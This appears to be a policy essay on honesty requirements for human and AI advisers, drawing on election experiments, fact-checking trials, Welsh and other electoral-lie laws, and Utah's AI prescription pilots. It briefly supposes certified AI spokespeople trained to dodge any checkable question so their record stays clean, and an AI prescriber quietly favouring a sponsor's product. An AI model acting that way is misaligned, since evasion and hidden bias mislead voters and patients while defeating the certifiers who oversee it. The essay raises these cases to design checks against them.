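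The fall in generosity follows from what a selfish official stands to lose. Suppose such an official values next year's income at 80% of this year's, and voters remove anyone who breaks a promise. Taking the whole budget once is worth 1. Keeping a fifth of it every year is worth 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 and so on, which also adds up to 1. The official therefore has no reason to honour a promise to keep less than a fifth, and voters who can watch the official's conduct learn not to believe such promises. (This leaves out whatever the official would receive after returning to private life.)

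When voters cannot see whether officials kept their promises, a selfish official breaks any promise, so only promises from people who dislike lying have any value. These people may make very generous promises and keep them, partly to stop a worse candidate from taking office. In Lang and Schudy's theory, secrecy therefore may or may not cost voters money overall. In the experiment it did, which modestly supports checking politicians. But a rule-maker who publishes records of broken promises should expect candidates to promise less, which does not by itself mean worse government.

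Most participants and outside observers thought that candidates should keep their promises whether or not anyone could see. Secrecy changed behaviour much more than it changed moral standards. Candidates' expectations of one another may also matter. In another laboratory election, only about half of the candidates told the truth even when their interests fully matched the voters', because they expected their rivals to lie. A certificate might help there by letting each candidate see that a rival is honest.

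### Who chooses to run

Voters can elect an honest candidate only if one is running. *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk* (Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider, 2020) added a nomination stage to the laboratory election. Two people in each of two parties first spent money to improve their chances of becoming their party's candidate. The two nominees then made promises, and the winner divided the budget. Everyone stated in advance what they would promise and what they would give, so the experimenters could see how the losers would have divided the budget.

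Someone willing to break promises has more to gain from office and should therefore spend more to win it. The results supported this prediction. When voters could not see the spending, people who spent more went on to tell bigger lies and give voters less. Voters received about 9% less than they would have without this effect.

When voters could see the spending, heavy spenders were no longer significantly more dishonest. In theory, dishonest people avoid conspicuous spending because voters would take it as a warning. The evidence that showing voters the spending helps is weaker than the evidence for the problem, since some of the predicted differences between the two versions could have been due to chance.

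The same pattern may not hold in every country. Fehrler and colleagues cite a study in which Indian students who cheated in a laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs, and a similar study in Denmark that found the opposite. People who expect to profit from corruption may be drawn to a profession known for it and put off by one with a clean reputation. Either way, a rule that only changes how voters judge the final candidates comes too late to affect who sought the nomination.

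### What checking does to politicians

Fact-checkers can influence politicians who fear their verdicts, even if few voters read them. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) tested this with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states during the 2012 campaign. Some received letters warning that fact-checkers were active in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The others received either a letter without the warning or no letter.

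About 1% of the warned legislators later received a negative rating from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact or had their accuracy questioned publicly, compared with 2.7% of the others. That rate is more than 60% lower, but the comparison rests on few cases, roughly 4 of the 390 or so warned legislators and 21 of the rest. Fact-checkers examine only a small fraction of what state legislators say, so many other false statements may have gone uncounted in both groups.

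Ma, Bergan and colleagues (2023) later ran a conceptual replication on misinformation that political elites shared online and did not find the same deterrent effect. The two studies measured different behaviour, so the second does not show that the first was wrong. Together they give a rule-maker little reason to expect a warning letter to change what politicians say in general.

A real fact-check may work better than a warning. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio ran a randomised trial with Italian members of parliament and the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica (*Fact-Checking Politicians*). Politicians made fewer incorrect statements after the organisation publicly corrected them. They also appear to have made fewer checkable statements, so part of the improvement came from greater vagueness.

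Voters learn something when a minister stops saying "unemployment fell by 3%" and gives the correct figure, but switching to "working families are doing better" only makes the minister harder to catch in a falsehood. A fact-checker who counts false statements would record the same improvement in both cases. Publishing the number of checkable statements as well would help readers see whether ministers had become more accurate or less specific.

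### Whether supporters mind being lied to

Politicians have less to fear from a correction if their supporters believe it and vote for them anyway. In *Processing Political Misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed Americans true and false statements that Donald Trump had made during his first presidential campaign, then told them which were false. Afterward, Trump's supporters believed the false statements less but were just as willing to vote for him.

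Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) found much the same in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, which tested corrections of Trump's claims about rising crime. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably people saw him.

A supporter can have sensible reasons for this. Someone who cares mainly about taxes or abortion may prefer a dishonest candidate with the right policy to an honest one with the wrong policy. A voter who already assumed that all politicians exaggerate also learns little about a candidate's character from one corrected statement. These experiments show that a few exposed falsehoods were not enough to outweigh everything else, but supporters may still value honesty.

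A known lie may sometimes even help the politician who tells it. Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, had participants judge candidates in an invented student election. Participants whose group had reason to see the existing leadership as illegitimate could regard an obvious liar as the more authentic candidate, because breaking the rule against lying signalled that the candidate was not part of the establishment. A certificate from an official body would probably count against a speaker with such an audience.

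People also disagree about whether an honest politician is one whose statements are accurate or one who seems to mean them. These standards correspond roughly to the truthful adviser and the honest adviser. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy as a marker of honesty* connects this difference to how people react when a politician breaks democratic norms. Participants tolerated violations more when the scenario described the politician as truthful.

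Honesty may have affected participants' judgement because the experiment had drawn their attention to it. The paper cites earlier work in which lies did not significantly change voting intentions when people were not asked to think about honesty, and other work in which people judged liars more harshly when they were thinking about honesty. A certificate displayed throughout a campaign might keep voters thinking about honesty. It could then do harm as well as good, because a speaker with a reputation for honesty may get away with more in other respects.

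### AI spokespeople and ministers

AI systems have held a few political roles, mostly delivering messages for people who keep the authority. In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a computer-generated spokesperson for consular news. Officials write the statements, and each video carries a code that links to the text on the ministry's website. Viewers can use the code to confirm that a statement comes from the ministry, but not to judge whether the ministry is telling the truth.

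Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. The decree creating the post left Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked. A company bidding for a contract therefore had to trust the people who controlled the system, including the state agency that built it. The company would have learned very little about those people from the system seeming honest.

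Voters have had few chances to choose an AI system. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to let an AI version of himself gather residents' views and guide his votes in parliament. He received 179 votes. He was an unknown independent and nobody had certified the system as honest, so the result doesn't show whether voters would accept an AI system from a major party, or one certified as honest.

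What follows is inference from studies of human politicians. A party could replace its human spokesperson with an AI system certified never to state what it disbelieves, but the system would not decide what the party does in office. Party leaders who plan to raise a tax could keep the plan out of the system's data, just as a fund company could withhold a fund's returns from its adviser. Voters would need the certificate to cover what the leaders told the system as well as what the system said.

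An AI office-holder could in principle make a much more credible promise than a person. In the Bonn elections, voters had to rely on a candidate's conscience for the 60% they got. If an AI system allocated a budget under published instructions, a certifier could test before the election whether it would share out 200 of the 450 tokens. But anyone who can rewrite the instructions after the election can break the promise. The promise is reliable only if the law prevents such changes or makes them public in time for voters to react.

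A party with popular plans would gain most from a certified spokesperson, as the candidate at 0.1 does in the earlier example, while a party with unpopular plans would do better to keep its human one. If certification were voluntary, voters could therefore learn something about a party's plans from its choice. For this to work, many voters would have to notice the choice and discount the human rival's larger promises, and the laboratory elections don't show that they would discount them enough.

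Committed supporters would probably change their votes least, but honesty could still decide close elections. Suppose 45 of every 100 voters always support one party, 45 always support the other, and 10 are undecided. If a certificate wins the first party six of the undecided voters instead of five, that party wins by 51 to 49. The same certificate would not change the outcome in a district where 60 of every 100 voters are loyal to one party.

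Rules for human candidates, such as the Welsh law on false election statements, would make their obligations and those of AI spokespeople more equal, but AI would still have the advantage in scale and speed.

The Italian trial also gives a reason to expect certified spokespeople to become evasive. A party could keep its system's record perfect by training it to avoid any question with a checkable answer. Evasion is easier to measure in an AI system than in a politician, because a certifier can put the same thousand questions to every party's system and publish how many each one answered. The certifier could also publish the responses to a question such as "Will your party raise income tax?", so that even voters who never talk with the systems could see one party's refusal next to the other parties' answers.

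## Choosing how to treat human advisers

After deciding what AI advisers must prove, a rule-maker must also decide what to require of the human advisers who compete with them. The six main options are to apply the rules only to AI systems, make certification voluntary, let humans get verification through a checked AI system, extend honesty duties to humans, make every adviser liable for results, and reserve some jobs for people. Most of these can be combined, and the best combination is probably different for pensions than for elections.

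### Binding only AI systems

The simplest policy applies honesty requirements only to AI systems, as M-26-04 and the FTC proposal do. A regulator could introduce it quickly, because a certifier can test a model thousands of times and the rule doesn't restrict what people may say.

Its main weakness is that one company can use both kinds of adviser. The fund company's certified AI system could describe Fund A accurately and then offer the saver a call with a human "specialist", who promises that the manager will earn back the fee. The AI system has not lied, and its certificate may make the saver more willing to believe the person it recommends. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat the referral as part of the AI system's advice and hold the company responsible for what the specialist says.

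The effect on competition depends on how many clients look for the certificate. If few do, human salespeople gain, because they can promise more than a certified system can. If many do, AI companies take clients from honest and dishonest human planners alike, because the rule doesn't help clients tell them apart.

### Making certification voluntary

Under a voluntary scheme, applying is some evidence of honesty, and small firms that cannot afford the test can stay in the market. A regulator could also open the scheme to human advisers. Undercover visits cost too much for one planner, but a professional association could split the cost among its members and choose at random which of them to visit.

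Suppose an association of 1,000 planners, 200 of them dishonest, pays for 500 visits a year at $400 each. That costs $200 per planner, or $2 per client if each planner has 100 clients. If a visit exposes a dishonest planner 60% of the time, and each planner has a 50% chance of one visit each year, about 66% of the dishonest planners will be caught within three years. If the association expels them and no honest planner fails by mistake, about 92% of the remaining members will be honest. These rates are invented, but they suggest that fairly strong verification of human planners could cost little more than the $1 per client that an AI company might pay.

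The scheme has two weaknesses. Applicants choose their certifier and will tend to prefer a lenient one, and the savers most at risk may never ask for a certificate. Planners who join would gain clients from those who don't, and AI companies would lose some of the advantage they would get from an AI-only certificate.

### Letting humans borrow verification

A human adviser can use a certified AI system in two ways to make advice easier to verify. The adviser can let the system make the recommendation under an objective that the saver can see. In Erlei's market, the experts who had chosen a generous objective won most of the business this way. Or the adviser can make the recommendation and have the system check it, for example by comparing every fee in it with the prospectus. The saver could also ask the system whether the adviser had left out anything important.

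Both arrangements combine an AI system's knowledge of forty funds with a planner's knowledge of the client. But the system can only check claims against the information it has, so it can confirm the fee on Fund A but not whether the planner really expects the manager to do well. A planner who delegates can also enter false information about the client, such as a high tolerance for risk, to make an honest system recommend the wrong fund.

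Planners who use AI would probably gain clients from those who don't. The suppliers of the checks would earn money from both AI and human advice, and a supplier that also sold advice would have a reason to judge its rivals harshly. A regulator should therefore keep the business of checking advice separate from the business of selling it.

The option to prove one's honesty can also become pressure to do so. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains how this happens with personal information in general. His first example is a car insurer that offers up to 25% off to drivers who let a monitor record their habits. The most careful drivers accept first, and unravelling follows until refusing the monitor looks like an admission of bad driving. This time, people disclose information about their private lives.

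Peppet mainly argues that giving people legal control over their data does not protect their privacy here, because each person voluntarily gives up the data for a reward. He quotes an executive of a company that was installing iris scanners across a Mexican city: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

The same could happen to planners. Suppose 800 of 1,000 planners are honest, and all are allowed to record their meetings for a certified system to check. If 700 honest planners and 20 dishonest ones choose to do so, 100 of the 280 who refuse are honest. A saver who reasons correctly would then lower the estimated chance that a refusing planner is honest from 80% to 36%, although that planner's advice has not changed.

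Savers may not reason this way, given how little the listeners in Jin and colleagues' experiments inferred from silence. The pressure would probably come first from planners' employers and liability insurers, who deal with many planners and eventually see which ones cause losses.

### Weighing the privacy cost

Much of the loss of privacy would fall on clients, because the recordings would include their illnesses, debts and divorces. A client who wanted a private conversation might no longer find a planner who offered one. Some clients would withhold information the planner needs and get worse advice as a result. AI advisers have a similar problem, since their logs contain the same secrets.

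One of Peppet's examples suggests a way to limit the loss of privacy. An insurer gives a discount to teenagers whose parents receive data from a monitor in the car, but the insurer never sees the data. A planner's device could likewise check a conversation, report only the result, and delete the recording, although someone would have to inspect the device. Checking only the written recommendation would be simpler. It would catch a misstated fee and expose much less about the client, but it would miss a spoken promise.

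The law could also limit the pressure directly. Peppet considers three kinds of rule: "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use". Applied to planners, they might forbid employers to demand recordings, planners to advertise that they record, or insurers to base prices on whether planners record. Each would protect planners who value privacy but disadvantage honest planners who want to prove themselves, and Peppet acknowledges that such rules are paternalistic. For advice about money, checking written recommendations and forbidding employers to demand more seems a reasonable compromise.

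### Extending honesty duties to humans

Certified planners already owe their clients a legal duty, so extending honesty duties would affect politicians most. Wales has recently gone further than the rest of the United Kingdom. The Senedd, the Welsh parliament, passed the Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act on 17 March 2026. The Act's part on elections took effect on 27 June 2026, according to Law Wales' official summary, *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026*. Since then, Welsh ministers have had a duty to prohibit false or misleading statements of fact made or published before or during an election to affect who wins a seat.

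The Act does not itself ban anything that candidates say. Barajas-Servin (2026), in *When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable*, explains that the ban will take effect only when ministers write a new Conduct Order, the regulations for Senedd elections, and the Senedd approves it. He expects this before the 2030 election. The governing party, Plaid Cymru, pressed for the ban but holds only 43 of the 96 seats. The Welsh Government's *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that the Act requires ministers to create the ban, rather than just allowing them to, because the bill passed so late in the parliamentary term.

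The section of the Act that creates the duty, *Power of the Welsh Ministers to make provision about Senedd elections etc*, leaves most of the important decisions to the Order. Ministers may ban only false statements or misleading ones too, and may limit the ban to certain subjects, speakers or periods. They may require that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly, and may create criminal offences. The ban applies to publishing as well as speaking, so it could presumably also cover a party that publishes an AI spokesperson's answers.

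Critics object mainly that nobody yet knows what counts as false or misleading. According to an analysis from Bangor University, some members worry that politicians will avoid contentious subjects for fear of prosecution. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression, requires any restriction to be clearly defined, proportionate and necessary. The Senedd's standards committee was "not convinced" that a new offence would restore trust. Another committee objected to creating a crime through regulations.

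One answer supporters gave the Senedd to this was that its members must already speak truthfully and correct their errors, so better enforcement adds no new restriction. That is a good argument for sitting members, but it doesn't cover the challengers, campaigners and newspapers that the new ban could also apply to.

A ban could also give speakers time to correct themselves. Under a 2024 proposal described in BBC News' *Ban on Welsh politicians lying promised by 2026*, politicians would have had 14 days to withdraw a false statement, and a successful prosecution would have barred them from the Senedd for four years. Such a deadline lets people who made an honest mistake avoid punishment, but a liar could also use it by withdrawing the claim after most voters had heard it.

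Barajas-Servin recommends starting with three kinds of deception that a judge can identify without deciding political disputes. These are falsehoods about how to vote, demonstrably false claims in material that a campaign controls, and synthetic recordings of candidates. The same reasoning favours limiting an AI rule to fees and contract terms.

### What other countries' courts have allowed

South Australia's law is close to this narrow approach. As Barajas-Servin explains, it applies to electoral advertisements containing a statement of fact that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. It doesn't cover opinions or predictions. The Electoral Commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw or retract the claim. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in 1995, but AUSPUBLAW's *Are Truth in Political Advertising Laws Constitutional?* (2022) questions whether that decision still holds,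 because Australia's doctrine on political speech has since changed.

*Truth in political advertising*, a researcher's article in Open Forum, found that this law and a similar one in the Australian Capital Territory are effective. This supports the narrow approach, but it does not show that politicians there have become more honest in speeches and interviews. A law on advertisements may also not cover what a party's chatbot tells a voter in private.

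Canada's elections law bans certain false claims about candidates, such as inventing a criminal record. Parliament removed the word "knowingly" from the ban in 2018, but a court ruled that the law then restricted speech too much, and Parliament restored the requirement that the speaker know the claim is false. A rule-maker may therefore be unable to give humans and AI systems the same duty. A regulator can penalise a company for an AI system's negligent falsehood without asking what the system believed, but a prosecutor may have to prove what a person believed in order to convict them.

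The United States has much less room to punish lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Six justices found that the law violated the First Amendment, though for different reasons. Four of them said that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false, and suggested that a public database of medal winners could expose such lies. The decision left laws against fraud and defamation in place, so Congress can still punish a financial planner who lies to sell a fund.

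A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law on campaign lies in 2016, even though the law applied only to speakers who knew their statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In 2010 an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, wanted to put up billboards saying that Congressman Steve Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion. The group based this claim on his vote for the Affordable Care Act, but whether the Act funded abortion was in dispute. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission, and the group challenged the law. The Supreme Court let the challenge go ahead in 2014. The appeals court then found, among other faults, that the state did not screen out frivolous complaints and that a speaker might not be cleared before election day.

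In American politics, therefore, it would be hard to require people to prove as much as AI systems must. It may also be hard to impose such requirements on AI systems. If courts treated an AI spokesperson's answers as the party's own speech, a compulsory certificate for campaign systems would face similar objections.

Where honesty duties are lawful, they would help honest human candidates by penalizing rivals who lie. As in Kartik's model of lying costs, audiences could then learn more from uncertified human speakers. AI spokespeople would still have an advantage because they can be tested before the campaign, while a court can judge a person's statement only after it is made.

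### Making every adviser liable for results

A liability rule treats humans and AI systems alike and can be applied without a theory of what either believes. It also eliminated the difference in trust between them in Erlei's experiment. But the experts in that experiment always knew how to solve the client's problem, and everyone could see whether they had solved it. Pension advice is harder to judge by its results, because a pension can lose money after good advice or grow after bad advice.

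Suppose a client loses money after 30% of honest recommendations and 50% of dishonest ones, and the adviser must pay $1,000 after every loss. An honest adviser then pays $300 per client on average, and a dishonest one pays $500. If a dishonest recommendation earns an extra $250 in commission, the adviser still gains $50 by making it. The payment would have to exceed $1,250 to remove the temptation, and an honest adviser would then pay more than $375 per client on average. Clients would pay most of that through higher fees.

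Liability works better when the result reveals the quality of the advice, as when tax authorities reject a return. A pension regulator could make advisers liable for making false statements about fees and for recommending unsuitable products, but not for ordinary market losses.

Broad liability would favour large firms, because one bad year could bankrupt a planner with 100 clients. But an AI company with a million clients could face claims from all of them at once after a single error, because they all rely on the same model. Both kinds of adviser would need insurance or capital and would have a reason to refuse clients with complicated problems.

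### Reserving roles for humans, and opening them by stages

The most protective policy reserves some jobs for people. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). A doctor who misleads patients can lose their licence and career, which matters when patients cannot judge the treatment themselves. Reserving a job for people also makes sense when no available test would catch a dishonest AI system.

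The policy blocks all competition from AI, including competition that would benefit clients. It protects incompetent and dishonest professionals along with good ones, and people who cannot afford a professional may get no help. It therefore needs a way to allow AI advisers once the evidence justifies it.

Utah is trying one. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system treats only adults, does not treat severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. Human review decreases in three stages:

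1. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it.
2. The system then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check only a sample.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) lists the conditions for moving to the next stage, including 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The company describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% monthly sample in the third, but ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

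The stages limit how many people a bad system can harm, but the early evidence is thin. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, a system that agrees with physicians only 92% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Another Utah pilot, by the company Legion, has a stricter standard of more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

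The reviewers' independence also matters. One of the physicians overseeing the Nolla pilot is the company's chief medical adviser, who has a reason to agree with its system, while dermatologists who compete with the company would have a reason to disagree. The state could avoid both problems by choosing reviewers at random from licensed physicians and hiding from them whether a prescription came from an AI system or a person.

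Agreement with physicians also tests competence more than honesty. If two creams would work equally well and a sponsor makes one, the system could choose the sponsor's cream every time and no physician would object. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses this separately by requiring Nolla to disclose sponsorship when it advertises a product. The contract also bars Nolla from selling patients' data, suggesting that the state endorses it, or using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that its system's output causes. Patients must still prove that the system caused the harm, so the liability term is weaker than a full liability rule.

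Many doctors dislike the approach. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board demanded the immediate suspension of an earlier refill pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" of safety and governance. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, says that a state can waive only its own laws, so federal medical device rules may still apply to the Nolla system.

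Staged entry gives human professionals a new but shrinking job as reviewers. If each patient gets one prescription a month, physicians who review 10% of the prescriptions need only a tenth of the hours that reviewing all of them would take.

### Knowing when a policy is failing

The warning signs differ by policy, and a regulator should decide in advance what would count as failure under each one, because companies and professions will defend an arrangement that suits them.

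| Policy | Sign that it is failing | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bind only AI systems | Companies pass clients to a human who closes the sale | Send undercover clients who accept the referral |
| Voluntary certification | Nearly all applicants pass, but complaints do not fall | Compare complaints about certified and uncertified advisers |
| Borrowed verification | Clients stop telling planners about debts or illness | Survey clients anonymously before and after |
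| Honesty duties for humans | Candidates make fewer checkable claims, or rivals flood the regulator with complaints just before a vote | Count claims and complaints by date |
| Liability for results | Advisers turn away clients with complicated problems | Track refusals and fees |
| Roles reserved for humans | Prices and waiting times rise, or people approve an AI system's work unread | Record prices and the time spent on each approval |

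### Three cases

The choice among the policies depends partly on whether anyone can fool the check, whether the adviser can stay silent, whether the audience discounts silence, and whether the audience rewards honesty. These conditions differ greatly between a pension adviser, a campaign spokesperson and a broker who arranges a sale between two firms.

| | Pension adviser | Campaign spokesperson | Broker between two firms |
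|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fool the check? | Rarely on fees, more easily on forecasts | Yes, by keeping plans out of the system's data | Yes, by giving the broker false records |
| Can the adviser stay silent? | Yes, unless the law lists what it must state | Yes | Yes, and on price limits it should |
| Does the audience discount silence? | Too little | Probably too little | Probably, because firms investigate |
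| Does it reward honesty? | Partly, if it sees the adviser's objective before choosing | The evidence is weak | Yes, because honesty makes sales possible |

The most urgent problem with the pension adviser is what the adviser leaves out. The law should require every adviser, human or AI, to state in writing the annual fee, what the adviser earns from the sale, and the cheapest comparable fund. A judge can check all three against records. The saver would have learned from the third statement about Fund B, which would be worth about $17,000 more than Fund A after 30 years. Advisers should be liable if these statements are false.

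Once everyone has to state these facts, a certificate matters mainly for forecasts and opinions. There, the AI system keeps an advantage only if the certifier can test what the system believes. The planner can have the written recommendation checked too, and still know the client better than the AI system does. If a regulator also admits AI pension advisers in stages, it would have to compare what the system recommends with and without the company's instruction to sell Fund A, because it cannot wait for harm to appear, as Utah can with a skin reaction.

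A certificate would probably be less useful for the campaign spokesperson. The re-election data on Spanish mayors do not show whether honesty helps or hurts a politician, and a party can keep its plans from an honest system. The useful duties are narrow and apply to both people and AI systems, such as a ban on false polling dates and faked recordings. A regulator could also require public lists of each AI system's instructions and the questions it refused to answer. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Liability for results makes little sense here, because a policy may fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Decisions should stay with people whom voters can remove. In the United States, much of this would probably have to be voluntary.

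The broker has the best prospects. Suppose one firm wants to sell another a used machine that is equally likely to be sound or worn. The buyer would pay up to $100,000 for a sound machine and $40,000 for a worn one. The seller would accept no less than $80,000 for a sound machine and $30,000 for a worn one. A buyer who cannot tell the difference will pay at most $70,000, so a sound machine never sells. If the buyer can trust the broker's word that the machine is sound, the sale goes through and the two firms share a gain of $20,000.

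A certified AI broker could supply that trust if the seller has not given it false maintenance records, so the buyer should send its own inspector or let the AI read the machine's sensors directly. A human broker can compete by promising to pay the buyer $60,000 if the machine turns out to be worn. If the broker is wrong about 5% of the machines it calls sound, the promise costs an average of $3,000 per sale, which still leaves most of the gain. Two firms with lawyers can write such a contract themselves, so voluntary certification and agreed liability should be enough.

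The rule does have to let the broker stay silent about price limits. If an AI broker said "the seller will not go lower" whenever that was true and refused to answer at other times, the buyer would know from each refusal to keep bargaining. An honest broker can keep the limit secret only by refusing every question about it, even when the true answer would help the seller.
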